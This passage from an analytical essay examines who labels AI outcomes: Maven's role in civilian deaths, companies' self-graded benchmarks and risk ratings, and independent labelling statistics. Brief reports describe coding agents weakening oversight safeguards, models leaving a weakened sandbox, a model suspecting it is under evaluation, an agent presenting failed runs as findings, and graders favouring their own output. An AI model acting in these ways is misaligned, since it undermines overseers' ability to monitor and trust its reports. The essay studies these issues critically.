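*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how the Pentagon trained Maven's algorithms on huge quantities of drone video and other images. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over with a platform that combines the different feeds.

Maven's computer vision has a narrower task than Lavender. A detector that finds every vehicle in a video does not establish whether the people inside are fighters. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Because Maven correctly detected a vehicle,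 a test of object detection would count the case as a success regardless of who was inside.

The same analysis, which The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), examines what happened to civilians after Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. It uses records from Airwars, a British casualty recorder, to compare alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists the numbers. The third row of the table is derived from the first two.

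| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The difference between one strike in seven and one in five is about six percentage points, with a standard error of about five, so it could easily be due to chance.

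Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase in strikes, but one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, so it may account for some of them.

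A stronger study would compare AI-assisted strikes with others carried out in the same months under the same rules. Outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon classifies the number of strikes that used Maven and rarely discloses which ones did. The analysis supports its conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but it does not show that Maven increased harm.

Information about the software's accuracy is also patchy. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of footage from there.

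### Official claims that AI improves targeting

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Better detection could protect civilians, for instance by revealing people near a target whom a tired analyst would miss. The company's statement, as Bot Mutiny reports it, contains no figures on civilian harm.

Officials have offered more evidence of speed and volume. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had helped identify targets for the US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, reprinted from The Independent, quotes her as saying that there had been "more opportunities to target" in the previous 60 to 90 days. Finding more targets is an improvement only if the additional ones are correct.

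A strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in strikes that officials had acknowledged carrying out with AI assistance. Late in 2024 the military said that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and in July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man. Central Command said it "did not know" about AI's part in the strikes, despite what its technology chief had said. If the command does not keep records of AI's part in its strikes, it cannot calculate an error rate for Maven.

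### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

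Debate over AI's role in the strike began within weeks. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review, based on interviews with officials involved in it. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Some accounts claimed more than this evidence supports. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, blames AI alone in the headline but lists the other causes in the article.

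The Pentagon had still not published its review in late October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is unclear how much that person relied on Maven and whether they had time to check its recommendation. It is also unknown whether analysts working without Maven would have noticed the school.

The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike is an outdated label. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military's intelligence record had not been updated. If Maven recommended the site because of that record, a test that used the record as ground truth would have scored the recommendation as correct. A person who checked the recommendation against the same record would also have approved it, so someone needed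 to look at a recent image of the site to catch the error.

### What casualty recorders can supply

Casualty recorders collect local reports, photographs and witness statements about each strike, and judge who was a civilian independently of the attacker. Their records have sometimes come before official admissions. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) reported that the US government had acknowledged these deaths in Yemen, after Airwars had documented the bombing campaign strike by strike. The military does not always confirm such reports. In the first half of 2019, Africa Command tracked seven reports that American and allied attacks in Somalia had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to The Intercept (2020), but it acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year.

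The recorders' labels are uncertain, partly because the recorders may not know who carried out a strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that attribution has become harder as other countries have begun operating there, and that in 2024 Airwars added a category for unknown international forces. Another organisation gathered much of the data from before 2019, and about three of the four years in the Maven analysis fall before then.

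Airwars also publishes ranges, because local reports disagree. Its page for the whole campaign since 2007 lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions. The Maven analysis, however, counts at least 25 deaths in one period and at least 79 in another, and the two periods together last four years. The combined minimum of 104 is higher than the minimum for the entire campaign. The analysis may have included strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces less firmly, or Airwars may have revised its records. Either way, the minimum depends on which reports a recorder accepts.

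It is often harder to establish how many of the dead were civilians than how many people died. Gaza's health ministry does not separate civilians from militants in its count, which DW notes also leaves out people buried under rubble. ACLED, which tracks political violence, does separate them. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports that ratio, which is approximate and implied by ACLED's data, for people killed by the Israeli military between March and September 2025. The ratio depends on deciding who was a militant. Neighbours may not know that a man belonged to an armed group, his relatives may have reasons to deny it, and the group may have reasons to claim him.

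Even perfect records of the dead would not be enough to calculate a targeting system's precision, because casualty recorders cannot see whom the software flagged, which flags led to strikes, or whom the army decided to spare. They can establish that particular strikes killed civilians, and an army could use those cases to find out whether the software, an analyst or an old record was at fault. The recorders would also need the list of AI-assisted strikes to calculate an error rate.

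*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

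## AI companies grading their own models

Anyone with an account can use most of the models that AI companies sell, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests that companies publish about their own products. Nobody outside an army can do the same with its targeting software. But outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased AI model, or one that relies on the company's own staff and records. Two claims from November 2026 rest largely on evidence that outsiders can't reproduce. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, estimated that AI agents completed 46% of certain research tasks without help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk from a powerful new model as low.

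### Tasks, settings and scoring guides

A company that tests a model chooses the tasks, and that choice can change which model scores highest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167, so each company could truthfully advertise a win.

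Results for the next versions of these models varied just as much when outsiders chose the tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on work that Epoch's staff do.

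The effect of task choice can be harder to judge in safety tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model caused fewer "misaligned outcomes" than any other leading model it had tested. The test used computer tasks that OpenAI had selected to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI sensibly ran every model in the same generic test program, without the extra protections in its own products. But tasks that testers find by attacking one model tend to be hardest for that model, so the ranking may depend on whose models the testers attacked to assemble the set.

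Scores also depend on the settings used in testing. OpenAI attributes a higher score for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, to two settings, one of which let the model retain its earlier reasoning. Both scores are real, but the lower one applies to customers who leave those settings off.

The scoring guide defines success, much as Sweden's two-day rule defined fraud. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave real programming jobs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. Its code passed the project maintainers' automatic tests on 38% of the jobs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR also reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none good enough for a maintainer to accept unchanged. The model therefore did more than a third of the work if "done" means passing the tests, but may have done almost none if it means ready to use.

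Outside benchmarks contain bad labels as well, and companies sometimes find them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that this popular set of programming tasks had faulty tests and that some of its material had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and a higher score would suggest that a model had memorised what the tests required. A company has a motive to find fault with a benchmark on which its models do badly, but independent reviewers find many faults too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reached verdicts on four benchmarks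 in October and judged three of them flawed.

### The 46% of research tasks

In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That September, it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The technology site Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade".

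The 46% comes from a November sequel with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It concerns agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, writing code and running programs as they go. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

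| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks are ones that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents during their work. This makes them more realistic than exam questions, but the 46% is a share of the tasks researchers delegated, not of all their research. The work they kept for themselves has no labels, just as a welfare agency has no labels for claims it never investigates.

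OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise cannot be attributed to better agents alone. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers went from delegating one monitoring task for every nine coding tasks to delegating equal numbers of each, the combined success rate would rise from about 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. However, OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would make the success rate understate the agents' progress.

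In its September report, OpenAI used another AI system, which it called an "agentic classifier", to judge whether an agent had completed a task. It counted only tasks for which it could find a ground truth outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports may differ in some details.

Leaving out unresolved cases can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier cannot determine the outcome of 350 out of 1,000 tasks, and agents completed 299 of the other 650. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The lower half of that range may be more likely, because agents usually do best on tasks with clear outcomes, such as code that either runs or crashes.

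OpenAI deserves credit for headlining this figure, because "without human intervention" is a demanding condition. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Counting assisted successes as well would have more than doubled the rate for those tasks.

The hours are estimates too. METR, by contrast, bases its measure on how long its tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it fits a curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's "50% time horizon" and β sets how steeply success falls, the curve is

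chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its time horizon. If an agent's horizon is three hours and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is 1, then mistaking 90-minute tasks for three-hour ones will make the agent seem to complete two-thirds of three-hour tasks instead of half.

METR's measure is unreliable above 16 hours, because METR has too few tasks that long. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell, and that the topics were public. A company could train its models on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

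### Epoch AI's hand-graded tests

Epoch graded AI models by hand on tasks from its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of items it met on the scoring guide that Epoch would apply to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

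In the second round in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

| | OpenAI | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | OpenAI's researchers, by delegating them | Epoch's staff, from their regular work |
| Who judged the results | an AI classifier (September method) | Epoch's staff |
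| What the percentage counts | tasks completed | items met on a scoring guide |
| Figure for autumn 2026 | 46% | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Tasks completed to the required standard | 46% | none |

By the measure OpenAI used to get its 46%, Epoch's 65% would be zero. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because OpenAI's researchers could pick tasks that suited the agents, and a small test can miss a fair amount of ability. If the 11 tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that could complete 24% of that work would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing them all.

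Hand grading catches failures that an automatic check might pass. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budgets (limits on text length) so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could have counted the task as complete.

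Epoch is not an entirely neutral judge. Its staff wrote the scoring guide and graded models that could take over their own jobs. They also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The reason is understandable, but if they drop every task that models have mastered, the results will always suggest that models have mastered none. If they had kept the task, Fable 5.1 might have completed one of 12.

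A third test used judges from outside both organisations. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers obtained the main questions of two unpublished AI papers from their authors, then gave agents thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Those authors had no stake in selling the models, but two papers are a very small sample, and people may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own.

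### When the grader is another model

Companies use models as graders because people are too slow and expensive to read millions of outputs. OpenAI's classifier is one example. Anthropic similarly measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude.

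Models can favour their own writing when they act as graders. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed this for summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), and found that training models to recognise their own text better also made them favour it more. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that graders also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Replacing the grader with a rival company's model may therefore only partly solve the problem.

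A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so measuring bias requires a separate judgement of quality, usually from people. In Epoch's November tests on realistic work, current models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch considered better. This shows that the bias persists in the strongest models, but it doesn't give a rate for correcting the scores of OpenAI's classifier or Anthropic's index.

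The formula for recorded precision also applies here, with completed tasks in place of correct flags. Suppose a grader accepts every task that an agent completed and also 20% of those it failed. A true completion rate of 32.5% would then appear as 46%, and a true rate of 3.75% would appear as the 23% recorded for March. OpenAI's figures would overstate what agents can do but understate how fast they improved, since the true rate would have risen almost ninefold while the recorded rate doubled. If newer agents also became better at making failed work look finished, the grader would accept more failures over time, and some of the recorded improvement would be false.

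AI graders are weakest where success is a matter of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI in one task, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A company that lets models write its tests and mark the answers relies on both skills.

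The system being tested can also interfere with the checks. EconoTimes, citing an OpenAI incident report of October 20, reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

A risk rating is harder to check than a success rate, because it concerns harm that may never occur. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The rating concerns what the model itself might do, not whether criminals could misuse it.

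Some of the evidence came from a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in that test, but its difference from Opus 5.5 is negligible.

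Anthropic could not calculate the label "low" from the 3.1% alone. It also had to judge how often real work would give the model such an opportunity, how much damage could follow and whether somebody would notice in time. Suppose the model behaved in real use as it did in the test. If one session in 10,000 offered an opportunity, the model would take it about three times in a million sessions. If one in 100 did, it would take it about 310 times. Someone who accepts all of Anthropic's measurements could still disagree about whether either number is low, but Anthropic decides what counts as low.

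The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of the model before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic had noticed something similar and acknowledged that it makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may behave the same, and good results alone can't show which. The finding therefore weakens the evidence for the rating without contradicting it.

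Companies also decide what to do about such findings and how much to publish. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) identified 179 significant risks that outsiders had found in leading models. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, and the public would have no way to know.

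### Who pays for a benchmark and who sees it first

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, so a grader has little discretion. The dispute over it was about OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI but did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems.

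When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%. Epoch's test and OpenAI's own differed in the version of the model, the amount of computing and the set of problems, so the result is not evidence of cheating. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest version of the benchmark, according to Latent Space. If a model does as well on problems whose solutions its maker has never had, the maker's access to the other solutions probably made little difference.

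On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies neither write the questions nor choose the winners, but they can decide which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that companies could withhold scores they disliked. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct for luck, but the company would still have picked the version that best suited the Arena's voters.

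The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from the Arena's contests, which they could use for training. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that private testing was open to every company. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which makes competing models, so they also had an interest in the result.

Rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but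 made more mistakes.

Which company's model did better on those factual questions depends on how the scoring guide treats refusals. Suppose one model declines 70 questions out of 100, gets 20 right and gets 10 wrong, while another declines 10, gets 50 right and gets 40 wrong. The second gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones. A company that defines the score can choose a definition that favors its own model. When companies test each other's models, each model is scored under a definition that its developer didn't write. Competitors also have less reason to flatter each other's products, although both benefit if the public comes to believe that AI companies can supervise themselves.

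### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, by contrast, a company can publish a label that nobody has to take on trust. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Anyone can run the program, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or profits from it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof checker verified the argument, but people still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the theory physicists had in mind and judge what the result was worth. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas,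 Gross and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. The result settles half of a famous prize problem, but a proof checker cannot determine what the prize requires or who deserves the credit.

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers, also needed outside interpretation. The company published four papers in November with machine-checked proofs. One described a new attack that could have seemed to threaten the codes the United States has adopted as standards. The proof showed that the mathematics was right, but not what it meant for people who use the codes. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break those standards, though the panel expects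 the attack to improve.

Ordinary mathematical papers fall in between. The Rundown AI reports that on October 6, OpenAI released a large set of results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. People outside OpenAI could check those manuscripts for mistakes, but they can't check the tasks behind the 46%.

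### Why companies test in-house

Companies have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can examine a model during training, before outsiders can use it, and compare versions with and without safeguards. They also have records of real work. The 46% figure has problems, but it measures something that an outside benchmark would probably miss, and calculating it required access to what OpenAI's researchers were doing.

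A company can act quickly on its own test results, even when they are inconvenient. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments, and in the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The overall loss was smaller because work on other models expanded and made up about 85% of the reduction.

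The engineers who built a model also usually know which settings bring out its full ability. An outsider who tests it with poor settings may conclude that it can't do something dangerous when it can. Keeping test questions secret can also help. Publishing questions about biological weapons, for example, might help someone build a weapon, and future models might learn the answers in training.

OpenAI says it balances openness against the need to protect security and proprietary information. That may justify withholding descriptions of individual research tasks, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of tasks that its classifier left out as uncertain, which would reveal very little to a competitor or an attacker.

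A company can also let outsiders examine its confidential evidence, as Anthropic did with METR in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the basis for METR's conclusions.

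## Independent labelling: how it is done and how far it can be trusted

An evaluator that publishes how it chose its cases, what the labellers saw and how often they disagreed can ask readers to take less on trust than METR had to. The method is much the same for benefit claims, gunshot recordings and deleted posts.

### The procedure

Take the agency from the first example, which ran its classifier over 20,000 benefit claims and flagged 1,000. An independent check would go like this:

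1. Write down what counts as fraud, and what evidence would prove it, before anybody looks at a case.
2. Draw claims by chance from the 1,000 flagged ones and, separately, from the other 19,000.
3. Mix the two groups together and remove the classifier's score and the agency's verdict from every file.
4. Give each file to at least two people, who work separately.
5. Let them answer "cannot be determined", and publish how often they did.
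6. Publish how often they disagreed.

Writing the definition first stops the agency, or its critics, from trying several and keeping the one that gives the most convenient number. In Sweden, raising the cutoff from two wrong days to four cut estimated fraud by about three-quarters.

Even when the classifier's score is hidden, labellers can often guess which claims it flagged. A flagged claim usually has a thicker file, because an investigator has already interviewed the claimant and asked for bank statements. Labellers will also find more fraud in the thicker files because there is more to read. If thin files reveal only half of the 200 frauds that the classifier missed, its recall will appear to be 75% instead of 60%. Somebody therefore has to investigate the unflagged claims in the sample as thoroughly as the flagged ones, even though nearly all of those claimants are honest.

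### How many cases to check

Suppose a share *p* of the cases is positive and the evaluator wants a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence. The sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases. The result is largest when p is 50%, so an evaluator who has no idea of p uses that value. A margin of 3 percentage points then takes about 1,070 cases, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600. The size of the full set hardly matters if it is large, so 1,070 would do for Facebook's 24 million removals. Small sets need fewer, and about 520 of the agency's 1,000 flags would give the same 3 points.

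This margin covers only sampling error. If the labellers could not determine the answer for 107 of the 1,070 cases, precision would be uncertain by another 10 percentage points.

Recall takes much more work to measure, because missed cases are rare. If 1% of the unflagged claims are missed frauds, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 of them, give or take 6. Scaled up to all 19,000 unflagged claims, that is between 76 and 304 missed frauds. Even if the agency knew it had caught 300 frauds, its recall could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. To estimate the number of missed frauds to within a fifth, it would have to investigate about 6,300 unflagged claims. If a sample of 1,000 contained no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 57 missed frauds.

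An evaluator can save some work by checking more of the claims that scored just below the cutoff and weighting the results to compensate. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed frauds are among the 2,000 unflagged claims with the highest scores. Checking 500 of those and 500 of the remaining 17,000 would estimate the number of missed frauds to within about 90, compared with about 120 for a plain sample of 1,000. If the missed frauds were spread evenly, this design would be less precise than the plain sample, so it relies on higher-scoring unflagged claims being more likely to be fraudulent.

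### Correcting the institution's figures with a small sample

An agency that has labelled every case has information that a small sample lacks, even if its labels are biased. Statisticians use both sources in the *difference estimator*. Let *a* be the rate in the agency's records for all cases. For each case in the random sample, count "fraud" as 1 and "no fraud" as 0, and subtract the agency's label from the independent one. If *d* is the average of these differences, then

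estimated true rate = a + d

In the first example, the agency recorded 720 of its 1,000 flags as fraud, so a is 72%. Suppose outsiders relabel 200 randomly chosen flags. They agree with the agency on 116 and change the other 84 from "fraud" to "no fraud". Each change counts as −1, so d is −84/200, or −42 percentage points. The estimated precision is 72 − 42 = 30%.

This correction doesn't require knowing the share of errors that went unrecorded, but the sample can be used to estimate it. The outsiders found that 140 of the 200 flags were wrong, and the agency had upheld 84 of those 140, or 60%.

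How much the agency's labels help depends on how good they are. In the second row of this table, the outsiders change only 10 labels from "fraud" to "no fraud" and 2 from "no fraud" to "fraud". The margins of error omit a small correction for having checked a fifth of all the flags.

| Agency's labels | Recorded precision | Correction | Estimate | Margin, difference estimator | Margin, 200 outside labels alone |
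|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 72% | −42 points | 30% | ±6.8 points | ±6.4 points |
| Good | 34% | −4 points | 30% | ±3.3 points | ±6.4 points |

When the agency's labels are good, combining them with 200 outside labels gives an estimate about as precise as 720 outside labels would give alone. When the agency's labels are as bad as in the first row, adding them makes the estimate slightly less precise. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using a regression estimator to give the agency's labels less weight.

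The method fails if the agency chooses which 200 flags to hand over, because d then describes only those cases. The estimate also depends on the outsiders being right. If they wrongly cleared 10 real frauds, it would be 5 points too low.

### An urban-rural gap created by the labellers

Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, describe an audit that outside labels nearly ruined. The audit tested whether speech recognition software in India worked worse for some groups, as an American study had found for Black speakers. They recorded 112 high school and college students from cities and rural areas, who all spoke English as a second language. Freelancers transcribed the recordings, and the audit treated their transcripts as the correct answers when scoring software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

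The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the human transcript. On the raw transcripts, the software did much worse for rural students.

The research team then checked the transcripts against the recordings twice. In the first check, they undid changes transcribers had made to tidy the grammar or shorten a sentence. In the second, they restored filler words such as "umm" and words the speaker had broken off. After these corrections, the urban-rural gap disappeared, and the error rate for all three products fell to nearly 10%, the level the industry recommends.

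The rural students made more grammatical mistakes. The transcribers, who lived in cities, corrected those mistakes even though they had been told not to, while the software transcribed the words as spoken. If a student said "he go to market" and the transcriber wrote "he goes to the market", software that got every word right would be scored as making one substitution and one omission in five words, an error rate of 40%.

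These transcribers were experienced and had no stake in the result. Hiding the software's output from them would not have helped, and a second transcriber from the same city might well have made the same corrections. The researchers found the problem by going back to the recordings, which was expensive. They cleaned the transcripts themselves and the sample is small, so the study does not establish that the software treats rural and urban speakers equally in general. But it shows that an audit can find a disparity that exists only in its labels.

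### Experts who needed help

Some cases are too hard for a qualified person to label well in one attempt. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes an attempt to test software that checks the claims in AI-written research reports. The company asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to verify claims in their own fields. It included some claims whose correct labels it already knew, without telling the specialists which ones. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of those claims correctly.

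Hiring more specialists would have improved accuracy only slowly. If each claim had been a yes-or-no question and the specialists had made mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would have been right about 70% of the time.

Amazon instead let its fact-checking software challenge the labels. When the software's verdict differed from a label, it had to supply evidence and a written argument. A reviewer compared these with the original reasoning and changed the label if the challenge was stronger. After four rounds, the labels' accuracy on claims with known answers had risen to 90.9%.

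That is a large improvement, and the hidden claims make it credible. But the procedure gives up blinding, since the reviewers read the software's arguments before deciding whether it was right. It also re-examines only the labels the software disputes. If the software and the specialist make the same mistake, nobody re-examines the label, and the mistake counts as a success. Amazon reports that its fact checker scored 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, against 69.1% for an earlier research system, and some of that advantage could come from this procedure. Reviewers could find out how much by also re-examining a random sample of the labels the software accepted.

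Hidden cases with known answers are worth including in any labelling exercise. An evaluator can use them to measure the labellers' error rates, then correct the results for those errors, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests.

### The same archive under two sets of labels

Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, measured how much a score depends on who supplied the labels. The models assigned subject categories to records of scientific reports held by the US Department of Energy, using each report's title and abstract. Vasquez trained them on the archive's existing subject labels, which he calls "silver" labels. He then tested them against other silver labels and against "gold" labels for 1,000 randomly chosen records he had reviewed by hand.

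The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision *v* and recall *r* as 2vr/(v + r) and reach 1 for a perfect result.

| Trained on | Tested on | Broad categories | Detailed subjects |
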